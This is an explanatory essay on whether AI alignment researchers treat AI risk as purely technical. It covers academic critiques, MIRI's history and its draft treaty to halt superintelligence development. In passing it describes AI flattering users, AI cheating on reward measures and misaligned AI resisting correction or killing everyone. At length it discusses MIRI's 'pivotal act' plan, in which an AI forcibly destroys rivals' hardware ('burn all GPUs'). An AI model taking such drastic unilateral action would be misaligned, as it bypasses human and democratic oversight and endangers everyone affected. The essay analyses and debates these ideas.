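# Does the AI alignment community treat AI risk as a purely technical problem?

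## What the charge says and whom it is made against

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The problem arises because engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust it repeatedly so that it scores better on some measure, and it may learn to score well without learning what the measure stands for. A chatbot, for example, may flatter a user who wanted a true answer. Researchers worry more about future systems that act on their own for long stretches and outdo people at most intellectual work. Such a system might resist correction if it had the wrong goals, and some researchers think the outcome could be human extinction. Technical alignment is the research on how to prevent such failures, mostly through training methods and tests, but also with tools for looking inside a model. Governance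 work deals with laws, treaties, institutions, standards and company rules for AI.

Critics say that people who work on alignment treat the danger from advanced AI as an engineering problem. In the critics' view, these people ask how to build a safe superintelligence (an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) but neglect to ask who builds it, who gains from it, and whether anyone should build it.

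Critics and defenders can easily misunderstand each other because "alignment" now has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when researchers who feared that AI systems would take control from humans began to use it. Many machine learning papers now call a model aligned if it reliably does what a user asks, such as following an instruction or describing a picture correctly. Other writers reserve the word for systems whose use does not worsen social problems like polarisation or discrimination. They want to align the deployed system in its setting, which makes the problem social by definition. The charge of treating AI risk as purely technical is made mainly against people who use the word in its original sense, about takeover.

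The way the field organised itself gives the suspicion some basis. Its founding worries came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and researcher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a research agenda with five goals: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing systems from cheating on their reward measure, helping human oversight keep pace with more capable systems, making trial and error safe during learning, and ensuring good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. All five are engineering problems, and none mentions companies or governments. But an agenda for machine learning researchers would focus on engineering whatever its authors thought about politics.

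### Solutionism and the courtroom algorithm

Solutionism means treating a social or political problem as one that technology can solve, without asking whether technology is the right answer. *Bias in the Machine?* traces the word to the technology writer Evgeny Morozov, whose 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* attacked the habit. A related idea is the "technofix", which *The ethics in sustainable AI*, following Sætra and Selinger, defines as a "technological remedy for a social problem" that needs little use of political power or economic incentives. Technofixes are appealing because people can use them without having to win a vote.

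Critics of AI safety borrowed one version of the charge from a neighbouring field, research on fair prediction software. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that this research falls into. One of them, the solutionism trap, is a failure to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology". Researchers fall into it when they start with a model and repeatedly add parts of the social context that they notice it ignores. Each addition may improve the model, but because the work starts from the technology and moves outwards, "there is never an opportunity to evaluate whether the technology should be built".

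Their running example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Judges consult it when deciding on release, bail or detention before trial. A fairness researcher will try to make the scores treat racial groups equally. Selbst and colleagues want the researcher to ask first whether a score helps at all if society aims to detain fewer people before trial, and to compare it with policies that need no score, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. A researcher who starts with the score never makes that comparison. Selbst and colleagues think the trap is most serious where people dispute what the goal means, because code fixes one definition, and where the social setting is too complex to model. Both conditions plausibly hold for "human values".

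They ask only that designers first determine whether a technical solution suits the situation and, if it does, proceed with the other four traps in mind. They call most individual papers in the fairness field excellent on their own terms and criticize the method those papers share. They also make an exception for tools that nobody can avoid building, such as the sentencing tool that a Pennsylvania statute requires. Many alignment researchers would claim that exception on the grounds that rival companies will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so the remaining task is to make it safe. But people dispute whether powerful AI is coming regardless, whereas anyone can look up the Pennsylvania statute.

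The two fields also differ in what "Should it be built?" refers to. In the courtroom, it refers to the software proposed as a remedy, and if nobody builds it the court carries on as before. In AI safety, the remedy is alignment research, so the question could be about either the technical fix or the advanced AI that makes it necessary. Critics mostly mean the advanced AI. Executives and governments are best placed to answer that question, and an alignment researcher at a university can ask it without having any power over the answer.

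Another of the five traps, the framing trap, sometimes fits the critics' complaint better than the solutionism trap does. It is the failure to model the whole system over which a social standard has to hold. For example, software that gives judges scores may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but the guarantee no longer holds once judges follow some scores and ignore others. Someone makes the same mistake if they expect a well-behaved AI model to produce a safe world regardless of what its owners do with it.

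### How critics carried the charge over to AI safety

In 2023 governments began to put money into AI safety, and academics outside the field began to ask what the money was for. One of them wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that "treating AI alignment as a technical problem puts power in the wrong place." The writer argues that the stated goals of alignment are too narrow, since a superintelligence could refrain from exterminating humanity and still do immense harm. On this view, safe AI would also require attention to exploitative labour, misappropriated data, ecological damage and the political economy of the industry. The writer thinks public debate and democratic institutions should settle which risks and values count.

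This comes closest to the strong version of the charge, which is that alignment researchers believe a technical solution would be enough to make advanced AI safe. But the article gives little evidence that they believe this. Its author reports that advocates of alignment expect disaster if nobody solves the problem, and that some groups want to "devote all our efforts" to it. Those are claims that a solution is necessary and urgent, not that it would be sufficient. The article quotes nobody who says that aligning AI would be enough, and towards the end its author accepts that alignment research may be useful.

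The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* supports the charge with a quotation from Bostrom, who said of alignment in the *New York Times*, "that's a technical problem". Even this is ambiguous, because someone can call alignment a technical problem while using another name for the political problems AI raises. To support the strong version of the charge, Bostrom would have to have said it about the danger from AI as a whole.

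Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the complaint in the journal *Science* the same year. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they called the "prevailing technical agenda for AI safety" inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". A sociotechnical approach studies technology together with the people, organisations and incentives around it. They noted that the British government had just invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI models, and that large companies were reportedly spending heavily on AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

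They object to what the field works on and what its funders pay for. Their criticism therefore supports the allocation version of the charge, that the community puts most of its people and money into technical work, whatever its members believe. Lazar objects to the proportion of technical work rather than to the work itself. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that at a November 2023 workshop that brought safety and fairness researchers together, he asked for "deep technical work" joined to something equally robust on the social side.

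Two years later, Pi (2025) invoked the solutionism trap by name in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, a short commentary from the University of Warwick. Pi cites Selbst and colleagues and lists three symptoms of the trap in AI safety. One is the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Pi describes as able to surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is inevitable. Pi writes that safety researchers busy themselves with AGI's risks while "treating its arrival as a foregone conclusion". Pi answers that expert predictions range from imminent breakthrough to doubt that AGI is feasible at all, that societies have limited even research on nuclear weapons and human embryos, and that believing AGI is inevitable helps bring it about.

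Another symptom is neglect of power. The companies that build advanced AI also pay for safety research and hire safety researchers, and Pi thinks this money shapes "which questions can be asked". The last symptom is rule by experts. Pi's examples are the British AI Safety Summit and an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco. Pi contrasts them with the French AI Action Summit, whose organisers gathered over 10,000 contributions from citizens.

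Pi's commentary mainly supports the inevitability version, the charge that the community asks how to make advanced AI safe and not whether to build it. The point about money offers a possible cause, since a company is unlikely to pay people to conclude that it should close. The complaint about experts gives less support to the charge that the community treats risk as purely technical. Pi objects to who was invited to a summit of governments, but anyone who convenes such a summit has already conceded that the problem needs politics as well as engineering. The commentary also gives little direct evidence about researchers. To show that safety people take AGI for granted, Pi cites OpenAI's publicity and its definition of AGI, but quotes no safety researcher who assumes that AGI must come.

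The charge is also made against people who want to stop AI development. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an end to AI development, as wanting a stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This fits the time-buying version of the charge, that the community values political measures only because they buy time for a technical solution.

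### What would count for and against each version

The strong version of the charge is about what researchers believe, so evidence about anything else bears on it only weakly. Support for it would include researchers writing that safety follows once someone solves alignment, or a plan in which the technical result is the last step and no political work remains. A survey asking researchers directly would help a good deal. The charge would be weaker if researchers commonly said that an aligned AI could still lead to catastrophe, for example because its owner misuses it or because competing companies cut corners. Such remarks carry more weight when unprompted, since few people will agree with a critic that they are naive about politics.

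Testing the allocation version of the charge requires data on job titles, grants and numbers of papers. A large or fast-growing share for governance would be evidence against it. Spending will exaggerate the technical share compared with headcount, because experiments on large models, unlike treaty drafting, require expensive computing. A lopsided split would not necessarily be a mistake. It might mean that the field drew its first recruits from computer science departments, or that donors found the technical work easier to judge.

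If the inevitability version of the charge is right, research agendas and company strategies will take the arrival of superintelligence as given and never weigh the option of not building it. Calls for a ban are evidence against this version, and so are published conditions under which a company would stop, provided the company keeps to them. People who have considered stopping and judged it hopeless are harder to classify. They did ask whether to build, so the accusation of an unexamined assumption doesn't apply to them. Pi would probably reply that enough such judgements together make a halt hopeless. That reply has some force, but it concerns the effects of their conclusion rather than how they reached it.

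One test of the time-buying version is what would end a political measure. A moratorium that lapses as soon as researchers can show a system to be safe fits the description, but one that also waits for public consent does not, and neither does a permanent inspectorate whose powers outlast any technical breakthrough. Supporters' reasons matter too, since someone may back protection for whistleblowers, or rules on who pays for damage, because these would be worth having even if alignment were easy. The word "only" makes this version hard to establish, because a law can buy time and also serve another purpose.

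A person can reject the strong version of the charge and still fit one of the weaker ones. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a paper on making the output of language models more diverse, admits that its own approach risks the solutionism trap. The researchers go ahead anyway, "not because technical solutions are sufficient, but because they are one lever among many". They therefore don't fit the strong version, but the allocation version can still apply to them because their hours went into technical work. If a thousand researchers hold the same modest view and all choose technical work, the field will have hardly tried anything else. Selbst and colleagues saw this pattern in fairness research, where individual papers were sound but the field as a whole had a blind spot.

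Someone can also work on governance while believing that solving alignment would be enough. A campaigner with that belief might expect alignment to take fifty years to solve and lobby full-time for a halt in the meantime. Any tally of who does what would count the campaigner under governance, even though they hold the belief that the strong version of the charge attributes to the field.

### The narrow and the broad community

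Whether the charge holds depends largely on who counts as part of "the AI safety community". The term can mean only people who do technical alignment research, or everyone who works to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including lawyers, civil servants, lobbyists and street campaigners. People in the field mix up the two senses. A commenter on the essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* complains that junior people use "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment" interchangeably, and that the name of a main discussion site for AI safety, the Alignment Forum, adds to the confusion. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field more broadly than either sense, treating alignment theory as one part of a discipline that should also cover bias, misinformation and privacy.

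The allocation version is trivially true of the community in the narrow sense, because technical researchers by definition do technical research, so it is informative only about the broad community. The strong version is more useful when applied to the narrow community, where the interesting question is what technical researchers believe about the limits of their work. It is too easy to refute for the broad community, since a single lawyer working on AI treaties is a counterexample. Both critics and defenders can confuse the two senses of "community". A critic can use evidence from a handful of alignment papers to draw a conclusion about everyone who worries about AI catastrophe, and a defender can answer a complaint about alignment researchers by pointing to lobbyists who have never trained a model.

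Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, try to debunk the popular division between "Ethics", people concerned with harms that AI already causes, and "Alignment", people concerned with future catastrophe. They first describe the stereotype of each group. The stereotypical member of Alignment fears human extinction, thinks the excitement about AI is justified, attributes much of the future to geopolitics and competition beyond anyone's control, and regards the problems as "technical in nature". Bristow and colleagues dislike this portrait enough to advise readers short of time to skip it and go straight to the debunking.

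The debunking rests partly on what the two groups have in common. Both groups, they argue, accept the need for robust regulation and support many of the same policy proposals. Both also worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and say that AI risk needs input from many disciplines. The other part of the argument is that two camps are too few, because open-source developers, security professionals, investors and regulators have their own outlooks, and many individuals hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

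If Bristow and colleagues are right about the common ground, the strong version is hard to defend, since people who think engineering is sufficient have little reason to ask for regulators. Yet in their list of real differences, they write that Alignment's work is "oriented towards finding technical solutions to abstractly formulated theoretical problems". So they reject the stereotype as a description of what the Alignment side believes, but accept something close to it as a description of its work, which is roughly the allocation version. They base this on what both groups publish, not on counts of staff or grants, and for the social make-up of the Alignment side they rely on a 2023 study of the community by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors.

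Some alignment researchers have since taken up part of the criticism. Thorburn later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) with a group that included the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. It proposes extending safety work to the systems of people and institutions around AI, and cites Lazar and Nelson for the idea. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) goes further and describes a "profound transformation" of the discourse on AI safety, away from a narrow focus on technical alignment. That claim is about what people discuss, which could change a great deal while most people in the field kept doing the same work.

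## The early plan to have a safe AI stop all others, 2000 to 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now campaigns for an end to AI development, but for most of its first two decades it hoped that a small, careful group would build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one, and then use it to stop everyone else. Few plans in the field come closer to an engineering answer to AI risk, so this is one of the best examples for critics who say the community treats the risk as a purely technical problem.

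### From a Friendly AI to a minimal one

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to build a mind smarter than any human's. The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early statement in which the institute guessed that its AI would overtake people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was confident that an AI of its own design would be friendly to humanity, and said that "if we didn't believe that, the Singularity Institute would not exist".

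Wei Dai, a computer scientist who began arguing against the institute's strategy in 2004, recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed AI up because he expected a superintelligence to have good values by default. Once Yudkowsky gave up that belief, the aim became a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence deliberately designed to have goals that are good for humanity. It would be a "sovereign", meaning it would act on its own judgement rather than carry out limited tasks for its operators.

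MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) reported that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the Friendly AI. That year MIRI also moved its effort from strategy research to technical research. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, a participant from MIRI gave as one reason for the move that "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will". The participant also expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the technical work. Neither reason implies that technical work is sufficient.

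People who were close to MIRI still disagree about how far it meant to build the AI itself. Wei Dai first described the plan as one to "take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, objected. Habryka says the MIRI researchers he had known for about a decade mostly wanted to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers conversations there about what an aligned AI should do to the world. She once suggested using it to make billions of dollars, and was told the act had to be much bigger than that. But she is also unsure how much MIRI expected to do on its own.

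### The 2017 plan

By 2017 MIRI no longer planned to build the sovereign as a first step. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had also concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, partly because money and talent were flowing into AI research. In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have to come first.

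MIRI wanted humanity to work out what the best long-run future is and bring it about. It thought that people knew very little about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to deliberate. It could not deliberate well while an AI might kill everyone within a few decades, so somebody would first have to end this "acute risk period". MIRI expected that to require some new technology, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period. Somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI to develop the technology needed.

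This AGI would carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks and have only the capabilities those tasks required, since developers would have to align every extra capability too. MIRI called it a "minimal aligned AGI". Harder problems, including how to align a fully autonomous AI, could wait for the stable period. Yudkowsky calls the intervention a "pivotal act", meaning a single large action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.

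MIRI also said that a group attempting this would need a long enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how its system solved problems. The group would also have to keep its research secret and have tight security, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

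Some readers mistook the whole chain for MIRI's own programme. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". MIRI worked only on the last link, helping future developers choose designs they could understand and align.

Bensinger also explained that by trustworthy command, MIRI meant that everyone in the project's chain of command would have to understand how dangerous and difficult alignment is, and that non-technical leaders could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. This would give the engineers a check on the managers, but the list includes no outside check on the engineers. MIRI said the developer might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration.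 The latter would presumably answer to governments, but MIRI did not make that a condition.

MIRI spent almost all of its own budget on technical research. It spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten more research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. They would help look for ways to build AI that did not depend on today's machine learning, which MIRI hoped would make it easier to align. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

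### Yudkowsky's argument that only a large act would do

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. By then he thought that nobody was on course to align a powerful AI, but he still believed that survival required a pivotal act. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its developers would get no second attempt.
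2. People cannot escape this by deciding not to build such an AI. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Within about two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a complete stop across the whole Earth.
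3. Building a weak, harmless AI does not help, because someone else will soon build a stronger one. (A sponge, Yudkowsky remarks, is also very safe.)
4. So somebody has to use an AI to do something large enough to prevent all the other projects from destroying the world.
5. A weak AI cannot do this. If the act took little capability, people could do it now without AI. Any AI that is able to do it is capable enough to be dangerous.
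6. The developers must therefore align an AI that has the power to kill everyone, and get it right on the first critical try.

Much of the argument depends on its second step, where Yudkowsky considers a worldwide stop to AI progress and treats it as something that will not happen. If governments could enforce such a stop, nobody would need an AI to do it for them. This step is a forecast about politics, but he supports it mainly with facts about chips and algorithms, along with the remark that the heads of some large AI groups openly disdain talk of AGI safety.

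Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy all the chips on which companies train AI models. He says nobody should actually attempt this. The machines would have to work in the open, all over the planet, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He chose the example partly because it slightly overstates how much power a real pivotal act would take, so people can test an alignment proposal by asking whether it would work on an AI that strong. He also expected every real candidate for a pivotal act to remain politically unacceptable, and an unrealistic example let him discuss the subject while truthfully denying that he was advocating what he described.

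Yudkowsky used "burn all GPUs" as a stand-in for the real act, which he thought would be nearly as drastic, so a critic who quotes it as his policy is wrong. According to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky had a specific task in mind and kept it secret. Wei Dai thinks this task had problems similar to those of burning all GPUs, which would fail because companies would start making new chips the next day.

### Critch's reply

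Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose work includes the risks that arise when many AI systems and institutions interact, had heard versions of this argument from dozens of people before Yudkowsky's list appeared. He answered them in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022).

Critch accepts both premises of the argument as he had heard it. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully. And if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. (He would prefer to say "the world allows", since he doesn't think the decision belongs to one group.) But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. Before a company reaches AGI, he argues, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential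 outsiders who hadn't believed them possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The argument for a pivotal act works only if the company has to do everything itself, by force and at the last minute.

He also thinks that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. By force he means things like hacking competitors, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threatening to do either. A lab with these plans would have to hire people who can tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would become unwilling to work with it. Rival companies would learn of the plan from departing staff. Some would race harder, because whoever finished first would control the future, and some would fear for their physical safety. Both groups would take more risks. The lab's own staff would feel pressure to use their AI quickly, before a competitor could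 defend itself.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning this.

In a second post in June 2022, Critch argued that many institutions and states could reach the same result together, piece by piece. One of his examples was a global "immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are scary, and that a proposal can easily sound gentler if its author leaves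 the details vague.

That is a strong reply to the example, because a worldwide network for destroying computers needs extraordinary political power however many institutions share the work. It is a weaker reply to Critch's April argument, which requires only that governments respond to evidence. Yudkowsky had answered that argument with pessimism about governments, saying he saw nobody in charge who would understand why anything drastic was necessary. One reader who had commented on the April post when it came out wrote over a year later that they should probably lose some credit as a forecaster. There was still no ban on AI research, and the reader expected none, but governments had moved slightly closer to stopping it.

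Critch had met at least a dozen people who earnestly advocated forcible pivotal acts, and more who joked about them in ways that were hard to interpret. When he pressed the earnest ones, they would say that labs should of course shut down other labs, and that "it's the only morally right thing for them to do". He did not think they were a majority among effective altruists and rationalists, the two overlapping movements from which much of the field came. As far as he could tell, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the view either. These are one man's impressions, and people who favour secret plans may not volunteer them, but they suggest that the whole community did not share the view, even in 2022. The idea probably had more influence than the number of believers would suggest, since one of them had helped to found the field.

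### A technical answer to a political problem

The pivotal act is the critics' best evidence. People who wanted to stop the world from building a technology would normally negotiate a treaty, pass laws and send inspectors. In MIRI's plan, an AI would stop it instead, and most of humanity would have no say until afterwards. Like other technofixes, this lets its users act without winning a vote. Under the plan, humanity would deliberate about its future once the danger was over. But by then a small group would already have decided who may build AI, and making such decisions is a large part of what politics is for.

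Yet the plan assumes that alignment is not enough. MIRI wanted whoever first built an aligned AGI to use it for a pivotal act, because MIRI believed that one safe AI would not stop others from building unsafe ones. Yudkowsky's argument starts from this failure of coordination between companies and countries. The strong version of the charge, that alignment researchers believe a technical solution would be enough, is therefore false of the people who designed the most technical plan in the field.

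In 2022 a reader asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the group that carried out the act. The reader pointed out that without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team and seize its AI. Yudkowsky agreed that even if someone solved alignment, there would be "a further sociological problem". This problem looked much less impossible to him than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

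The reader replied that they had not realised Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a significant political component. They worried that somebody might solve alignment while the political problem, even if it was easier, remained unsolved because nobody had been working on it. This allocation version of the charge fits MIRI well. MIRI's leaders knew that the plan required a trustworthy project with a long lead and, in practice, a friendly government, but they hired engineers. They could reasonably answer that a tiny nonprofit should work on the part it was best at, particularly if that part was also the hardest, though this would be a poor answer for a whole field.

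### Wei Dai's criticism of the race

Wei Dai argues that the early plan was bad even if alignment was easy. He expects people who defend it today to say that MIRI could not have judged the difficulty of alignment in advance, and that an easy solution might have existed.

One of his reasons is that building a sovereign AI would have required MIRI to rely on its own controversial account of what moral claims mean, which he thinks nobody should do with so much at stake. He had raised a similar doubt in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), asking how any team could justifiably believe that it had correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems, given how past attempts had gone. A small team working fast and in secret could also miss dangers that are hard to see. A team that recognised this would never launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and launching anyway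 would be reckless.

Wei Dai's other reasons are about power. If the plan had succeeded, a few people could have altered or destroyed the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known, so MIRI would have had to violate widely held ethical constraints. He cites the Statement on Superintelligence, a declaration that nobody should build superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. He also thinks the plan predictably drew others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and left little attention or money for people who wanted a pause. He wants safety advocates to stop resting their whole case on how hard alignment is, which is close to what the academic critics ask of them.

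Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Wei Dai in a comment that he described as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He doubted that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to a superintelligence, since Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail. Byrnes argued that Wei Dai's other objections apply to anyone who builds superintelligence. He said a large international project would also have to improvise its philosophy, would overlook hidden dangers, and would leave a few people with enormous power. As he understood it, MIRI's case had always been that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. So the two disagreed about whether it is feasible for nobody to build superintelligence.

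The inevitability version of the charge depends partly on how carefully MIRI and its followers considered that question. Wei Dai cannot remember MIRI saying, while it was pursuing its early plans, that no one should build AGI. Another participant, who came into the field after reading Yudkowsky around 2011, remembers thinking that AI research was bound to accelerate and that "we can't stop this", so the remaining task was to work out how to build a minimal AGI that could shut the research down. Looking back, this person does not know why they believed it, which suggests they had not examined the assumption, though this is only one person's memory. In his 2022 list, by contrast, Yudkowsky names a worldwide stop as the alternative and gives reasons for dismissing it.

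The time-buying version also has support. In a related exchange, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence and favours a ban on unsafe AI, wrote that even in nearly the best case governance "only buys us time". She thought the ultimate solution had to come from technical research. MIRI's 2017 chain is similar, except that an AI would provide the time. But MIRI wanted time for humanity to decide what kind of future it wanted, as well as time to finish the technical work.

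After ChatGPT's release, policymakers began to discuss extinction openly. MIRI changed its mind about what governments might do, and in 2023 it made policy one of its main objectives.

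## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to an international halt

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. To support that aim, it would explain the danger to policymakers and the public. It would also continue some research. MIRI had been behind the field's most technical plan, so its reasons for turning to politics are a good test of the critics' charge.

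### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI had long thought a worldwide agreement so hard to reach and enforce that it put more hope in a pivotal act. By the end of 2023, it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years away.

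In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. He presented this as the minimum governments would have to do to prevent disaster. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

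By then MIRI had slightly revised the political forecast behind Yudkowsky's 2022 argument. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

If governments won't agree to a moratorium yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch" so that they can shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. According to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, governments would have to find out who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of secure sites, and settle who can order a shutdown. The off switch would thus consist largely of registers, inspectors and a chain of command. MIRI hopes the off switch will attract people who reject a full ban, because it would also help with smaller accidents.

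At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change and said so in a note to the announcement. This person accepted a push for regulation in the short term but thought MIRI was better at research in the longer term and should keep a substantial part of its effort there. They wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether systems meet them. They also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from any big regulatory success in the next one to three years. The disagreement was about whom MIRI should try to persuade and whether technical evidence would persuade them better than philosophical argument.

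One reader of the announcement had the opposite worry from the academic critics. This reader expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage people from technical research, where they might have been useful.

MIRI's spending has followed its new priorities. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and projected about $8 million for 2026. The projection put $3.2 million into outreach and $2.3 million into research, with the rest going on operations. Most of the governance work falls under "research" in these accounts, and MIRI says it still supports only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. The allocation version of the charge fitted MIRI well in 2017, but it no longer does. (Anyone who counts governance work across the field will have trouble with cases like this one. MIRI's Technical Governance Team studies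 questions such as how an inspector could tell what a computer chip is doing, which is engineering in the service of a treaty.)

### The book and its argument

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die, and they say this is not hyperbole. They wrote the book to rally enough decision-makers and ordinary people to stop the race to build superintelligence, and they insist that the situation is not hopeless, since nobody has built one yet.

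The book's endorsers included a retired three-star general, the economist Ben Bernanke and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In its fundraising material, MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but adds that nobody yet knows how much of this will lead to action.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, complained that its argument had hardly changed since 2008. At the time, Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would write AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would get far. Today's systems are neural networks trained on human writing, and Collier thinks this training might make them more likely to absorb human values. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument never depended on how engineers would build the AI. He argued that any system able to do what people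 want from a superintelligence will be very hard to make safe, and harder still if its makers trained it without understanding it.

MIRI's political position depends heavily on this engineering dispute. Someone who sides with Collier has less reason to want a halt. Wei Dai's complaint that safety advocates rest their whole case on the difficulty of alignment therefore still applies in part to the book. MIRI makes a broader case in its draft treaty, appealing to people who put the chance of extinction at only 10%, and to people who don't worry about misalignment at all but fear mass unemployment, war or the misuse of powerful AI.

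### What the draft treaty would forbid

MIRI published a tentative treaty alongside the book. In November its governance team published a much longer version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and most with precedents from arms control. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, where each member has a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

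The main limits are on the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run takes. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.

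The ban would cover training runs of a size that is already common. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models, but developers could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement, about a fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

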